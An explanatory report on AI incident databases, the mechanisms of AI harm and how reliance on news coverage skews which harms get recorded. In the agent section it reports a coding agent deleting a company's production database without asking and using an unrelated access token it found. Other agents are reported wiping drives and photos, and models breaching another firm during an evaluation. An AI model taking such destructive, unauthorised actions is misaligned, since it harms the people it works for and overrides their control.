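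- **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that undresses people in photographs.
- **Misuse:** a user turns a system to a harmful purpose that its developer did not intend.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** somebody manipulates or breaks into the system itself.
- **AI failures:** the system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output.
- **Failures of human oversight:** the person who should catch a bad output does not catch it, or does not overrule it.
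- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but does damage in the place where somebody has put it.

Three of the six mechanisms of harm are intentional and three are unintentional. CSET had not chosen its original incidents at random, so Hoffmann checked the list of mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents.

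Much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the MIT tracker, where misuse is the largest category, comes from how the categories are drawn. Hoffmann's "AI failures" combine errors, hallucinations and bias. The three closest MIT domains (system failures, misinformation, and discrimination and toxicity) hold 753 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents, or about half, compared with 38% for malicious actors. Hoffmann also presumes that harm was unintentional in borderline cases, which raises the unintentional share.

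Hoffmann concludes that no single remedy can cover all six mechanisms, and that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. The second conclusion rests on examples, many of them simple single-purpose programs, rather than on a measured correlation. Measuring one would require knowing how widely people used each system, which AIID entries seldom include. The examples show that weak systems can cause serious harm, but they are much poorer evidence of how much risk a more capable system adds.

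### Errors in vehicles, clinics and robots

According to MIT, the overwhelming majority of the tracker's system-failure incidents are labelled "lack of capability or robustness". The label covers very different failures. Atherton's list for May to July includes a delivery robot in Chicago that reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in March 2026 because it did not detect the glass. In Miami, another delivery robot reportedly got stuck on railway tracks, where a train hit it.

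Other failures cause harm only when a person acts on the system's output. In Washington state, a transit agency's navigation system reportedly directed a double-decker bus to a bridge that was too low for it, and seven people were hurt when the driver followed the route.

Two kinds of medical case show why it matters whether that person can see the mistake. In February 2026, a reportedly AI-generated alert warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompted staff to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient. Fluids are a common treatment for sepsis but can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys can't remove the excess. A clinician stepped in, so Atherton describes the harm as averted. The AIID also has two entries on the TruDi navigation system, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its guidance allegedly contributed to two patients'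 strokes, in 2022 and 2023. Wrong guidance is harder to catch than a wrong alert, which a clinician can check against the patient's chart, because surgeons rely on a navigation system when the instrument's position is hard to see.

Some incidents happen because a system follows a mistaken human command. In June 2025, a US Navy unmanned vessel reportedly capsized a support boat after someone accidentally sent it a command.

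### An agent that deleted a company's data

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, have added a newer kind of error. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of a software company called PocketOS. A production database holds the live data that a company's customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reported that it took nine seconds and a single command. By Crane's account, several things had to go wrong:

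1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It did not stop to ask anyone.
3. It searched for a way to authorise the deletion and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production data.
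4. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the command deleted those too.

Crane blames systemic failures at two vendors. The agent was clearly wrong to delete something it had not checked, but a tired engineer could have made the same mistake, and the missing confirmation and badly placed backups would have made it just as damaging. PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* notes that the company eventually recovered the data, so the damage was less lasting than the first headlines suggested.

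The Verge also advises caution about the details, because some come from the agent. Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model generates such a "confession" after the event, and although it may be accurate, it isn't a record of why the model acted.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate these cases. They borrow from aviation the idea that accidents have a chain of causes, and they distinguish three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent had, including access to more tools than the task needs. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. At PocketOS, the token's excessive permissions were a contextual factor, and the agent probably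 made a cognitive error when it treated a test problem as a reason to delete live data. If training made the agent prone to such shortcuts, that would be a system factor, but nobody can tell from news reports. Ezell and colleagues point out that an investigator would need the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and details of its tools, which public databases usually lack.

Other entries from the same months describe similar incidents. Claude Code reportedly deleted the infrastructure, database and snapshots of the education site DataTalks.Club. Google's Antigravity reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive while clearing a project's cache, and Claude Cowork allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. In each case the task was small, but the agent had permission to delete far more than the task required. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage,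 whatever caused the agent's mistake.

### When the people in charge do not step in

Many organisations deploy AI expecting a person to check its output. Hoffmann's most striking example of this check failing concerns an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom could take to prove their language skills. The testing organisation, ETS, used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for several candidates. If the software flagged a recording, two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid.

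Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which would mean that nearly every candidate had cheated. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable, and the government cancelled thousands of visas based on their list. The software made the first error, but the 97% rate should have been enough to reveal it.

Hoffmann attributes the reviewers' behaviour to automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Both are hard to notice in a single decision. Apparently nobody looked at all the decisions together, though an analyst who did would have seen the problem at once.

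Sometimes people have good reason not to overrule a system. NarxCare, a program that many American doctors use, scores patients' risk of misusing or overdosing on opioids. The company that sells it emphasises that the score should only inform a doctor's decision. But many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences may therefore follow a score even when they know it is misleading. They prescribe less, and some patients with chronic pain struggle to get medicine they need.

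Drivers of partly automated cars have to watch a system that usually works and take over when it doesn't, but people are bad at staying alert for long while doing nothing. The US road safety regulator found many crashes in which the car had returned control to the driver less than one second before impact. These crashes are hard to blame on the driver alone, because nobody can take over a car in so little time.

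Explanations of a system's output and knowledge of AI don't always improve people's decisions. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations sometimes made people's biases worse. In other research, people who knew more about AI relied on its recommendations less, to the point that their decisions became less accurate.

### Working systems that cause harm

A system can do damage without anyone overlooking a mistake. Starbucks used an algorithm to match staff shifts to the expected number of customers, which saved the company money by shifting the uncertainty about demand onto workers. Even if the predictions were good, workers' schedules changed constantly at short notice, and their hours varied dramatically from week to week.

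In 2016, the Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. It eventually generated about 70 dispatches a day, roughly doubling the earlier number. Officers then took longer to respond to emergency calls and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. This harmed callers who had no contact with the system, and the harm became visible only when researchers compared response times before and after its introduction.

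Hoffmann treats both as integration harm. The Starbucks case could also count as harm by design, if managers knew what the schedules would do to workers and accepted it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether they did, so she presumes a lack of intent unless there is evidence against it.

### Hallucinations and the people who relied on them

A false statement usually does harm only when somebody believes it or acts on it. Invented legal citations are the best-documented example. Atherton's group for legal, policy and journalistic documents has 19 entries from May to July 2026, and at least nine of them concern court filings or rulings. In one of these cases, Westlaw's CoCounsel, an assistant made for lawyers rather than an ordinary chatbot, reportedly generated false quotations.

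Most of these cases follow the same course as the case of the lawyer's brief described above. Courts are unusually good at catching invented citations because the opposing side has a strong reason to look them up, so the damage is often limited to wasted time and a fine. But India's National Company Law Tribunal itself reportedly relied on invented precedents. Once a false citation enters a ruling, it can affect the parties' rights and mislead later courts.

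Other institutions have less protection. South Africa's draft national policy on AI reportedly cited works that don't exist, which suggests that nobody checked the references before publication. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article after attributing reportedly AI-generated text to a real software maintainer. In England, West Midlands Police reportedly relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot when deciding whether to ban supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from an away match. The reporter and the police could have checked the information, but the maintainer and the supporters had no chance to correct it before it was used.

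False accusations against named people also cause harm when readers believe them. The person accused may never have used the AI system and can't know how many people have seen the accusation. In late 2025, the AIID added two entries on defamation suits over statements by Meta's and Google's AI systems, which Atherton lists among that autumn's legal cases. Companies can be harmed too. In one entry, a security firm's AI-assisted report allegedly led others to block the web domains of a business called MeetingTV.

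Bad AI advice often harms the person who relies on it. Perplexity, an AI search engine, reportedly misstated research on chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which allegedly contributed to a delay in a patient's treatment. Wildlife agencies issued warnings after an AI summary reportedly caused a misunderstanding of hunting rules. In Tasmania, tourists reportedly travelled to hot springs that existed only in a tour company's AI-generated content. They had no particular reason to doubt the company, which could quite easily have found out that the springs did not exist.

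Not every user who fails to check is therefore to blame. A lawyer has a professional duty to read the cases in a brief, but a patient may lack the knowledge to assess a medical claim and may be using the search engine for that reason. Errors can also increasingly cause harm without a person acting on them, because an AI agent with the necessary permissions can act on its own false conclusion before anyone has read it.

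### Why biased decisions are hard to see

Some bias is obvious the first time it occurs. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) includes a case in which an automated passport checker in New Zealand rejected an Asian man's photograph because it classified his eyes as closed. An AI phone system at Washington state's licensing department reportedly failed to serve callers in Spanish when they asked for it.

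Bias in decisions about jobs, benefits and prison is hard to detect because each person sees only one result. A woman rejected by a hiring program can't tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same record. To find out, somebody has to compare many decisions, and the people who have the data are often the ones who would be at fault. Audits and lawsuits therefore uncover much of the bias recorded in the databases.

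In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The audit covered more than 18,000 people. According to Hoffmann, black defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, while white defendants were wrongly labelled low-risk twice as often as black defendants. After one defendant's sentence was reduced on appeal, a judge admitted that the score had influenced the original sentence.

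Even with a comparison of this kind, people can disagree about what counts as bias. In an invented example, a program labels each person in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of those it labels high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 80 |
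| Low-risk people who reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| All who do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, wrongly labelled high risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

People given the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but those who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be labeled high-risk if they are in group A. A judge who wants to know what a score means might call the program fair, and a defendant in group A who would never have reoffended would reasonably disagree. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally can't meet both standards of fairness. An annotator who labels such a case "bias" is therefore partly choosing between those standards.

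Lawsuits can uncover problems that operators have missed or ignored. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Many recipients' hours fell drastically although their needs had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The software mishandled conditions including diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

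Similar cases are starting to appear in employment. A 2026 entry concerns a claim that an AI-assisted layoff process at Meta disproportionately selected employees on legally protected leave. Such a pattern would show up only when many dismissals were compared. In another entry, Eightfold AI's hiring tools allegedly scored applicants in secret, and people who don't know that a program has scored them have little reason to ask for such a comparison.

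### Why bias filled the early collections

Bias was once much more prominent in the record. Wei and Zhou classified 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, mostly from the AIID, and allowed each to have several labels:

| Label | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Bad performance | 48 |
| Racial discrimination | 38 |
| Physical safety | 32 |
| Unfair evaluation | 22 |
| Gender discrimination | 19 |
| Privacy | 12 |
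| Illegal or malicious use | 11 |
| Mental health | 4 |

In Wei and Zhou's sample, racial and gender discrimination account for 57 of the 186 labels (31%), and malicious use accounts for only 6%. Counting unfair evaluation as bias raises the share for bias to 42%, but unfair evaluation also includes cases such as teachers objecting to an opaque scoring system, which may not have disadvantaged any particular group. Wei and Zhou chose incidents with detailed information, so their sample may favour cases that attracted long articles.

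Press coverage strongly influenced this mix. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, used software to group the AIID's reports by topic and followed the groups over time. In 2015 and 2016, the main topic was racism and sexism in search algorithms, with robots and self-driving cars also prominent. By 2019, coverage had moved from robot accidents, which affected few people, to systems with wider social effects, such as software that predicts crime. Reports up to January 2022 included many on bias in education, law and healthcare. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and reports on generative AI grew rapidly in 2023.

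The types of harm recorded also depend on the technology available at the time. Before convincing image and voice generators were widely available, fraudsters had less use for AI, while companies and governments were already using it to sort and score people. Incidents collected from those years would probably include many cases of bias and few of fraud, even if the press had covered all types of harm evenly.

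Discrimination and toxicity now make up 16% of the tracker's incidents. The share involving bias has probably fallen more steeply than the share for the whole domain, because MIT reports that within the domain, the proportion of unfair discrimination has fallen since 2020 while that of toxic content has risen. This doesn't show that automated decisions have become fairer, since biased hiring may take years and a court order to uncover, whereas a deepfake is visible as soon as it circulates.

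### One arrest, several kinds of failure

Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches are often cited as examples of AI bias. Hoffmann counted at least eleven such entries in the AIID, and the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, lists more than a dozen arrests across the United States. The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, shows why these arrests are hard to assign to a single category.

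While police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a series of bank frauds, facial recognition software matched Lipps to surveillance footage, and they pressed charges. WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four children. She spent more than five months in jail. Gall (2026) reports that her lawyer then found bank records showing purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The police interviewed her for the first time only after that, and she was free a few days later.

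The match was wrong, and it led to an arrest because oversight failed. An interview or a check of her bank records would probably have cleared Lipps much earlier. The interim police chief told the television network A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete", and the department has since adopted a formal policy on facial recognition. In September 2026, Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

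A policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads may not prevent wrongful arrests. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, already had such a policy, according to the complaint of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom its officers arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) notes that the detective does not have immunity at this stage. The court has yet to decide whether the detective relied on the match alone.

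It is harder to tell whether such an arrest also involves bias. Wei and Zhou cite research in which facial recognition software worked better for majority groups because its training data contained more of them. If a program produces more false matches for black people, they will suffer more wrongful arrests even if detectives are equally careless with everyone. But neither a single false match nor a list of arrests can show this. A researcher would need to know how often police searched for people in each group and how often the matches were wrong.

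An incident can involve error, bias and failed oversight at once, because these describe different aspects of it. Error concerns a single output, bias concerns how outputs differ across many people, and oversight concerns whether somebody could have prevented the consequences. The Arkansas algorithm made errors for people with particular conditions, and kept making them because officials did not act on complaints. The tracker has to put such a case in one domain, while Hoffmann's method allows several mechanisms for the same incident.

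The choice affects who seems responsible. If analysts file a wrongful arrest under system failures, the natural remedy is for the vendor to improve its matching software. Filing it under human oversight instead means the police have to require independent evidence before an arrest. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents (2025), attributes many of them to poor decisions by organisations, which supports looking beyond the software. Either remedy might have prevented Lipps's arrest, but checking her bank records didn't require better technology.

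## How does reliance on the news decide which harms appear?

Angela Lipps's wrongful arrest became public because journalists covered her months in jail. If detectives had questioned her on the first day and released her within an hour, the software would have made the same mistake, but probably no journalist would have heard about it and no database would have recorded it. Whether a harm appears in the databases therefore depends on much more than how often and how badly AI systems fail.

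### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from an event to a database entry as a funnel with six filters:

- **Detection:** the harm occurs, and somebody is able to notice it.
- **Attribution:** somebody recognises that an AI system played a part.
- **Recording:** somebody makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it, such as a journalist.
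- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
- **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The inclusion probability for a kind of harm is the chance that an event of that kind passes all six filters. It is the product of six chances, each measured among the events that passed the earlier filters. If half of the events that reach each filter pass it, 1 in 64 will pass all six, so about 16 of every 1,000 events would become entries.

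The chances multiply, so modest differences at each filter produce a large difference at the end. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each filter has a 53% chance of being included, while one with a 70% chance at each filter has a 12% chance. If the two harms were equally common, the database would hold about four and a half times as many entries on the first.

The differences between real harms are probably larger than that. Mengesha and colleagues contrast two cases. In one, an American chatbot produces a shocking output that goes viral, and the company issues a public statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. The chances in this table are invented to illustrate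 how the two cases could differ.

| Filter | Viral chatbot failure | Postcode credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% (the user sees the output) | 20% (each applicant sees one refusal) |
| Attribution | 95% (it obviously came from a chatbot) | 30% (applicants may blame their income) |
| Recording | 95% (the user takes a screenshot) | 50% (the lender may delete old decisions) |
| Disclosure | 90% (the user posts it) | 10% (only the lender has the data) |
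| Capture | 90% (large English-language outlets cover it) | 50% (a local outlet covers it) |
| Scope | 80% (it may have offended people without harming anyone) | 95% (lost credit is clearly a harm) |
| All six | 56% | 0.14% |

With these figures, the database would hold about 390 entries on chatbots for every entry on credit models, even if the two harms were equally common. A reader who treated the entries as a representative sample would conclude that credit models are almost harmless.

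This bias also exists outside AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite Rob Nixon's 2011 book on "slow violence", which argues that environmental damage that builds up over years attracts much less attention than a sudden disaster. They expect news-based databases to favour acute, dramatic and new harms that affect individual English-speaking consumers who can make themselves heard. Gradual harms spread over many people are less likely to appear, especially if the victims are poor or live far from the large news organisations.

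A lawsuit can overcome several of the obstacles that keep slow harms from being reported, as it did with the Arkansas home-care algorithm, and the judgment leaves a public record that journalists can find. Mengesha and colleagues therefore put bias cases that reach the courts in a middle group, along with incidents that academic surveys uncover.

Journalists have most influence over disclosure and capture. Detection, attribution and recording come earlier, and would limit any other register too. A law that requires companies to report harm can only reveal harm they have noticed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) gives a recent example. In summer 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with too few safeguards, and its models compromised another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered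 or disclosed. They apparently found these only because the first case prompted them to look.

Matias and Zhang add that developers often cannot observe incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also argue that the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI models, gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* likewise found that developers and users of AI systems report too little, though the incidents it studied had become public anyway.

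### Counts that do not depend on the press

Some harms also appear in court records, regulators' files or police statistics. Comparing these with the AIID gives a rough idea of how much the press leaves out, after allowing for differences in what each source counts.

The clearest case is invented legal citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about them, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for cases where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The list held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill AI, 2,184 on 10 October, a gain of about five a day, or some 460 over three months. Between May and July, the AIID added 19 entries on errors in legal, policy and journalistic documents, and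 at least nine of them concerned courts. That is roughly 2% to 4% of the number Charlotin's list gained over a similar period.

The press has little reason to cover most of these decisions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people who represent themselves. A tenant who cites a nonexistent case in a deposit dispute is unlikely to make the news, but a well-known law firm that does the same probably will.

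Novelty also affects which harms the news covers. In June 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The case became a landmark, but the two-thousandth case of this kind is hardly newsworthy. By November 2026, a legal magazine was covering the number of cases, in Robert's (2026) profile of Charlotin, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. If this is typical, articles about the trend replace articles about individual cases as a harm becomes more common, so each case is less likely to reach the databases.

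The OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025), an entry in the AIM, groups a guide for lawyers with an article about people who use ChatGPT in small claims cases. One such entry can cover any number of court decisions, so the number of AIM entries on this subject is a poor measure of how many decisions there have been.

Charlotin's list also undercounts the harm, because it includes only cases in which a judge noticed the false citation and wrote about it. The list is skewed toward the United States, which accounts for 1,492 of its 2,184 cases (68%). American courts hear a great many cases and publish many of their decisions online, which could explain the high share even if American lawyers are no more careless than others. Lee (2026) counts 100 UK cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, but this total includes suspected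 cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's figures.

### Crashes, frauds and break-ins

For self-driving cars, the gap looks even larger but means less. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Waymo accounts for about 68% of the crash reports, which would be roughly 700 in 2025 alone. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) links only 17 AIID incidents between 2019 and July 2026 to Waymo, and 12 to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

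Much of this gap comes from what the two sources count. One crash can lead to several NHTSA reports if more than one company files or if new information emerges. Most of the NHTSA reports concern property damage, not injuries. The duty to report also doesn't depend on who caused the crash, so a crash can count even if a careless human driver hit the robotaxi from behind. The AIID's editors would exclude that crash under their but-for test. They do include events that NHTSA's rule leaves out, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance without touching it. The comparison therefore isn't good evidence that journalists are ignoring hundreds of serious accidents.

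Fraud is closer to the legal citations, because the victims clearly suffered harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. About 4,400 of those complaints mentioned AI, and they reported losses of $632 million. The AIID has 21 entries from that year on investment scams that used deepfakes.

Each complaint comes from one victim, but an AIID entry can cover a whole scam. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many people had lost money in those 21 scams, its estimates ranged from 23 to 970,166. Nobody can therefore calculate what fraction of the victims the AIID covers. The FBI's figure is also uncertain. Some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudsters promised to invest the money with an AI trading program, and other victims may never have realised that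 a person on a video call was fake.

Most fraud victims don't complain to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. At that rate, the 4,400 complaints would represent about 92,000 victims. That estimate is probably too high, since people who lose their savings have more reason to complain than those who lose $50, but the true number is very likely well above 4,400.

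AI-assisted cyberattacks often fail the attribution filter. Banks and insurers usually investigate break-ins carefully, so detection and recording are less of a problem. Verizon, a telecommunications company that compiles data on breaches from investigators, insurers and police, recorded 50 confirmed breaches at large financial firms in the year to October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues believe almost all sophisticated attackers now use AI in some way, but they found no source showing which breaches involved it. For the same period, they found two matching entries in the AIID and four in the AIM. A company that discovers stolen passwords on a criminal forum can prove somebody broke in, but it usually can't tell whether a chatbot helped write the phishing email.

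The table compares the counts.

| Harm | Count outside the press | Count in the AIID | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented legal citations | About 460 court decisions in three months | 9 to 19 entries, May–July 2026 | Decisions against events |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | 1,021 reports in 2025 | 29 entries on Waymo and Cruise, 2019 to July 2026 | Reports count whoever was at fault |
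| Investment fraud with AI | 4,400 complaints in 2025 | 21 entries in 2025 | Single victims against whole scams |
| Breaches at large financial firms | 50 in the year to October 2025 | 2 entries in the same year | Role of AI seldom known |

The ratios vary too much for a single multiplier to correct the AIID's totals. A researcher who found that the AIID had recorded one in 30 legal hallucinations could not apply that ratio to scams or crashes, let alone to harms that nobody else counts.

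Sexual images of children are a special case because the press has good reasons to leave out the details. American online platforms must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they find it, whether or not a journalist hears of it. Platforms can detect these images automatically, while a newspaper usually needs a police statement, a trial or a family willing to talk before it can report a case. The centre's count of reports also differs from a count of incidents, because one offender can upload the same image to several platforms, and each must report it.

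### Do company filings fill the gap?

Companies are often the first to know that their AI systems have caused harm, and those listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important events. Chincholikar and Chawla tested whether incidents that were already public also appeared in companies' filings to investors. They planned the analysis in advance and began with the AIID's 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026. They matched 307 of these to 21 listed American companies. The rest involved private or foreign companies, organisations they could not identify with confidence, or unnamed groups such as "scammers". They then searched the annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events that each company filed in the 12 months after an incident.

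| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence, without the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about AI risks | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the technology and the harm for just 84 of the 278 incidents. A company that warns investors that its "AI products may produce inaccurate results" tells them very little about a chatbot falsely accusing a specific person of a crime.

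The seven incidents with a substantive disclosure mostly involved a large loss or a formal legal process. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose severe incidents than mild ones, but seven cases are too few to rule out such a tendency.

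This doesn't mean that the companies broke the law, which requires them to disclose information that a reasonable investor would consider important. A harm can devastate one person while barely affecting a company's profits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for 86 of the 307 incidents and Meta for 81, and few of those incidents could have noticeably affected either company's revenue. Because securities law is designed to protect investors, the disclosures made under it are a poor record of harm to everyone else.

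Chincholikar and Chawla point out that the study covers only incidents that the press or other public sources had already revealed. If a company disclosed a costly internal failure that no newspaper had covered, the study would miss it. But where the two sources can be compared, the filings add almost nothing to the news. Without journalists, investors and the public would have had only the filings, which give no specific account of 300 of these 307 incidents.

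### Harm to workers

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked at how the news affects the record of harm to workers. In August 2024, Ledford searched the AIM for American incidents since January 2023 that its software had labelled as affecting workers. The search returned 600 incidents, based on 6,744 news reports. The AIID had no such label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents it then held, searched the reports for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death", and read the 126 incidents that matched. In 57 of them, AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace.

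The AIM and AIID counts of harms to workers are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the AIID misses nine out of ten such harms. Of the AIM's 600 incidents, 35% were "future threats" that had not yet happened, which leaves about 390, whereas Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID's total. The AIM's label was also broad, covering engineers under pressure to build AI systems as well as people whose jobs those systems had changed. On the other hand, the AIM search covered only 19 months and one country, while the AIID search covered the whole database.

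The distribution across industries is more informative than the totals. In the AIM, incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation, and 70% of those were future threats. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and the press covered the strikes heavily. Ledford warns that the amount of coverage an industry receives may not reflect how exposed its workers are to AI. A warehouse worker whose software sets an exhausting pace has much less access to journalists than a famous actor who fears that a studio will copy her face. The warehouse worker may also fear losing the job by speaking up.

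The way journalists frame a story also affects whether anyone can find it later. In Ledford's AIID search, "scheduling" matched only six incidents, all about harm to workers. "Compensation" matched 33, but only 11 were relevant, because the word also appears in stories about payments to consumers. The 57 relevant incidents had 533 reports, or about nine each, nearly twice the database's average. The method may partly explain this, because an incident with many reports is more likely to contain one of the search terms. The search could easily have missed an incident that a single newspaper covered as a technology story without mentioning jobs.

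Journalists can also explain the same event differently. Amazon once developed a recruiting tool that ranked female applicants lower. Some articles blamed sexist training data, while others wrongly presented such algorithms as better than human judgement. An analyst who takes the cause of an incident from one article therefore depends on that journalist's understanding of the technology.

Ledford concludes that neither database was detailed or reliable enough to guide policy on protecting workers. The AIM has changed its software since then, so its labels may have improved, but harms that no journalist covered would still be missing.

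### Language and editors' effort

An event can pass the first four filters and still not reach a database because none of the database's contributors read the language it was reported in. The AIID came close to testing this between February and April 2026, when Atherton spent part of the time searching news sources and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed.

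The searches changed the record quickly. Of the 22 scam entries that the AIID added in those three months, nine came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, which together have about 15 million people. In one, a Facebook video misused the likenesses of an Albanian emergency doctor and a well-known journalist to sell a "miracle" cream. In another, from 2023, scammers had used the footballer Luka Modrić. The AIID had lacked these cases only because nobody had looked for them, since local journalists or fact-checkers had already documented them.

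Scams made up 22 of the 109 new entries, or 20%. Without the nine from the four countries, they would have made up 13 of 100. One editor's choice of languages raised the largest category's share by seven percentage points. A similar search in Bengali or Swahili might well produce a similar jump. It would probably also find other kinds of harm, since fact-checkers concentrate on false videos and claims and would rarely come across a biased credit model.

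Atherton points out that these scams depend on local trust. A fake doctor persuades people who recognise the real one, so the story may not interest an international news agency. The scams that English-language media do cover tend to involve internationally famous people, such as Oprah Winfrey or Elton John. A database that relied on those media would undercount such fraud and misrepresent how it works.

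Editors' effort also affects apparent trends in the record. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 than in the years around it, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than a real fall in incidents.

The AIM is less exposed to the habits of individual editors, but it can only use what news outlets publish online. A country with few independent newspapers will produce few articles about government misuse of AI. Whether a harm appears in the AIM therefore depends partly on press freedom, however good its software is.

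### The case for using the news

One advantage of news reports is that anyone can read them, so a researcher who doubts an AIID entry can check the articles. By contrast, the authorities don't have to publish the reports that companies file under the European Union's AI Act.

The news also covers almost every kind of harm, while most specialised registers exist because a particular institution needed one. No national register counts wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches in the United States, and nobody keeps a complete inventory of how often state and local police use the software. The AIID, which relies on news reports, is the fuller source on these arrests. For 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union documented two, while Mengesha and colleagues found six matching entries in the AIID, some of which may cover more than one arrest.

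The press can also be faster than official statistics. The AIID has 13 entries on deepfake investment scams from 2024, but the FBI's annual report on internet crime first gave AI its own section in the edition covering 2025. Newspaper readers in 2024 could have learned that criminals were using deepfakes in this way, though not how often.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat the databases as a lower bound. If an AIID search finds 21 scams of a certain type, at least 21 have occurred, and probably many more. They argue that because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice is likely to give a reasonable minimum for most types of harm.

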